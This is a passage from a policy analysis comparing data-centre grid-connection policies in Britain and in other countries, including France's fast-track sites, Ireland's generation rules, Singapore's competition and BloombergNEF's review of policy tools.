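In Singapore, all four winners of the second competition must build on Jurong Island, where JTC, the state's industrial landlord, is preparing a low-carbon data centre park. The government can easily require this because it controls the land, the capacity and the permission to build.

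France has the closest equivalent to a growth zone. By January 2026 the government had identified 63 sites with suitable land, grid capacity and local acceptance, and developers had secured 26 of them, according to the ministry document *Rencontres des centres de données* (2026). At five of these sites, the grid could supply more than 700 MW within three to four years. Review Energy's *France to invest 8 billion by 2030 to accelerate grid connections* gives a range of 700 to 2,000 MW for the five projects and an expected connection date of 2028 or 2029.

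RTE (2026) announced the first fast-track connection in January, for a project named Campus IA that could eventually draw 1,400 MW. Its backers include the Emirati investor MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance, the AI company Mistral and the chip maker Nvidia. RTE picks places where the high-voltage grid already has room and invites data centres to build there, instead of reinforcing the grid wherever a developer has bought land. This method works for users that can locate almost anywhere.

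RTE also plans to build ahead of demand in industrial areas, adding 9 GW of connection capacity around the ports of Dunkirk, Le Havre and Fos-sur-Mer by 2029 and another 5 GW in five smaller zones. This resembles the British plan to reserve capacity for a future growth zone. But in some areas RTE starts early work on the 400,000-volt grid only once companies have made a firm commitment to their projects, whereas in the British government's example, work would begin before the developer had bought any land. Adopting the French condition would make British customers less likely to pay for unused works, but it would also save less time.

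The state-controlled power company EDF also offers its own land. In June, it chose developers for two former power stations, according to BeBeez's *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects* (2026). In July, it invited proposals for a long lease on a third site, at Creys-Mépieu (EDF, 2026). Old power stations suit data centres because they already have strong grid connections, which is also part of the appeal of Blyth.

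In Texas, regional differences in wholesale electricity prices influence where data centres are built. Batch Zero should add information about where the grid needs new lines, but ERCOT does not assign data centres to zones.

Malaysia uses incentives to attract data centres. In January 2025 it agreed with Singapore to create a special economic zone in Johor, the state just across the strait, where qualifying companies pay less tax. Its main utility, TNB, had already opened a fast-track process in 2023 that aimed to connect data centres in about a year. Land and power are much easier to get in Johor than in Singapore, and developers who could not win capacity in Singapore could build there instead. But coal supplies more than two-fifths of Malaysia's electricity, so connecting a data centre quickly there can increase the amount of coal burned. A data centre in Britain would more often increase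 gas generation, or, on a windy night in Scotland, require no extra gas.

### What BloombergNEF found

The energy research firm BloombergNEF compared policies in 17 markets in *Powering the Data Center Boom*, published on 11 November 2026. It divided the policies into those that improve the quality of applications and those that speed up the processing of mature ones. Within these groups it examined seven tools: maturity tests, competitions, financial commitments, group studies, requirements to bring generation, flexible connections and special zones.

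The study assessed each tool on four criteria: how simple the policy is, how much it burdens developers, whether there is strong evidence that it speeds up connections, and whether it leads to cleaner power. The assessments are expert judgements, not a statistical comparison of waiting times. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a foundation that campaigns against fossil fuels, commissioned the study, which may explain why one criterion concerns climate and none concerns household bills.

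The main finding is that most of the policies are too new for anyone to tell how they affect waiting times or emissions. The details are more useful:

| Tool | What BloombergNEF found | Nearest British measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of maturity | Simple and now almost universal, with minimal evidence that strict tests bring faster connections | Gate 2 and Ofgem's proposed deadlines |
| Financial commitments | Stronger evidence, mainly from Ohio | Ofgem's proposed fee |
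| Competitions | Emerging where capacity is scarce, with very different criteria | Ministers' choice of strategic projects |
| Group studies | No evidence yet that Batch Zero has helped | NESO's batches |
| Bringing generation | Can speed up access, but may add gas plants | No general requirement |
| Flexible connections | Can enable faster connections | Available, without common terms |
| Special zones | Can speed up permits for projects near spare grid capacity | Growth zones |

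Britain is designing something similar to the competitions that other countries use to choose data centres. Singapore chooses projects that fit its national strategy, Spain ranks them by sustainability, and Germany's grid operators put more weight on technical readiness. None of the three considers price, although EDF does when it chooses developers for its French sites. Competitions can serve almost any goal, so the choice of criteria matters more than the decision to hold one.

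The evidence on financial commitments is also limited. BloombergNEF's Ohio figures count the requests that dropped out of the queue, which supports the claim that a substantial charge removes weak projects. But a queue can shrink without any remaining data centre getting power sooner. To show that the charge speeds up good projects, AEP Ohio would have to compare connection dates before and after the tariff.

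BloombergNEF also warns that "temporary" gas plants at data centres may keep running, and the British covenant carries the same risk. In many US regions, developers can also get power sooner by investing in new gas plants on the grid. BloombergNEF expects Ireland's rules to encourage gas as well, although the 80% renewable requirement should partly offset this.

### Britain beside the others

| Place | Who goes first | What a data centre gives | How the place is chosen | Position in late 2026 |
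|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Ready projects; ministers plan to add priority for strategic ones | Returnable fee; covenant tests for strategic sites | Growth zones; a discount in three northern regions | Gate 2 in force; priority, fee and discount not in force |
| Ireland | Network operators judge each case | Generation or storage to match its draw; 80% new renewables | Operators can refuse a congested site | In force since December 2025; court challenge under way |
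| Netherlands | Projects that relieve congestion, security and basic needs | No general duty to bring generation | Very large sites only in two northern municipalities | In force |
| Texas | Projects that pass tests of maturity and commitment | Fees and security; power cuts in an emergency | Regional power prices | Batch Zero approved; fees still a draft in June |
| France | Mostly order of application, with a fast track for selected sites | Lease payments at EDF's sites | Prepared sites near strong parts of the grid | First fast-track connection agreed; power due from 2028 |
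| Singapore | Winners of a competition | Efficient design, 50% green power, research and training | One island for all current winners | 200 MW provisionally awarded |

The promised discount is the most distinctive part of the British approach, because the government sets its size by region and says savings on constraint costs will pay for it. Ireland has a similar problem. In 2025 it lost a tenth of its renewable electricity to grid constraints, even though demand from large users rose by 9% (The Irish Times' *Tenth of Irish renewable electricity lost in 2025 due to grid constraints* (2026)). Extra demand uses surplus wind power only if the grid can deliver it there, and many Irish data centres are around Dublin. The CRU responded by letting operators refuse connections in unsuitable locations, but it did not introduce payments for choosing better ones.

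French law lowers network charges for large users that consume power steadily or off-peak, so the rebate mainly rewards them for when they use power. In May 2026 a French working group proposed extending it to sites on the local grids, in *Rapport Groupe de travail numérique sur l’électrification des usages* (2026). Regional prices in Texas favour every large buyer in a cheap area, while the British discount would go to one industry in chosen places.

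A discount has one advantage over the Dutch and Irish rules, which is that it leaves room for a developer with a good reason to build in the south, but it is also weaker. A company that values a site near London at over £80 million a year more than one in Scotland will ignore the discount, and the growth zone policy doesn't stop it from competing for grid capacity in the south. Britain could offer the discount in the north and still let network companies refuse or delay projects where the grid is full, as Irish grid operators already can.

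### Which foreign results would carry over

The Ohio result is the most relevant to a decision Britain still has to make. If British developers reacted to Ofgem's fee as Ohio's did to their tariff, the 73 GW data centre queue would shrink to about 32 GW at first and then to 14 GW, which is still more than twice what the government wants by 2030. The fee should shrink the British queue too, because a free place in the queue attracts speculators in either country. The size of the effect may differ, because Ohio's terms bind a customer for 12 years, while the British fee ends when the connection goes live. An Ohio developer can also move to the next utility, whereas a British one would have to leave the country to avoid a national fee.

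The French fast track is harder for Britain to copy. RTE owns the transmission lines and runs the system, so it controls most of the work needed to meet the connection dates it promises. In Britain, NESO makes the offer and a separate private company builds the connection. State-controlled bodies own RTE, and EDF can add its own land and power. France also exports large amounts of nuclear electricity, which is available when the wind isn't blowing, whereas Britain's spare supply is mostly Scottish wind. The nearest British match is Culham, where a public body owns the site, but it has no electricity discount and little visible progress.

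Britain could still do as France does and start from the places where the grid has room. RTE chose this approach, whereas DSIT asked local authorities and developers to propose sites and then checked their power supply. NESO and the network companies know where Britain's grid has room, and HM Treasury now promises to look for capacity with them. If Campus IA gets its first large supply by 2029, it will be the best test so far of whether prepared sites get power sooner.

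Singapore's competition depends on conditions that Britain lacks. Its government can compare 20 proposals for 200 MW because it has stopped everyone else from building data centres. British ministers would face some 315 projects, many with signed agreements. They could still run a small contest for a single block of capacity given up by a departing project, and set a minimum standard for efficiency and flexibility. The losers would keep their existing connection dates and would know the criteria.

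The Irish rules would suit the south of England better than Scotland. A data centre near London that brought its own generation and batteries would put less strain on the system on a winter evening. In Lanarkshire, a duty to support new wind farms could make the bottleneck worse if those farms were further north, where the site could not use their output. Storage would be more useful in Lanarkshire, because a battery can charge when wind would otherwise go to waste. A 500 MW site running at 80% of capacity would need over 1 GW of new wind to meet Ireland's 80% target, and those wind farms might take longer to connect than the data centre.

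Batch Zero is the least useful model for Britain for now, because NESO already studies projects in groups and Texas has not yet connected enough of its first batch to show a result. Britain could not adopt Texas's locational prices without changing its own electricity market, a change ministers decided against in 2025. It could adopt the emergency power cuts, because they do not depend on who owns the lines or how the market sets prices. If the rule applied to every large new data centre, ministers would not have to select individual sites.
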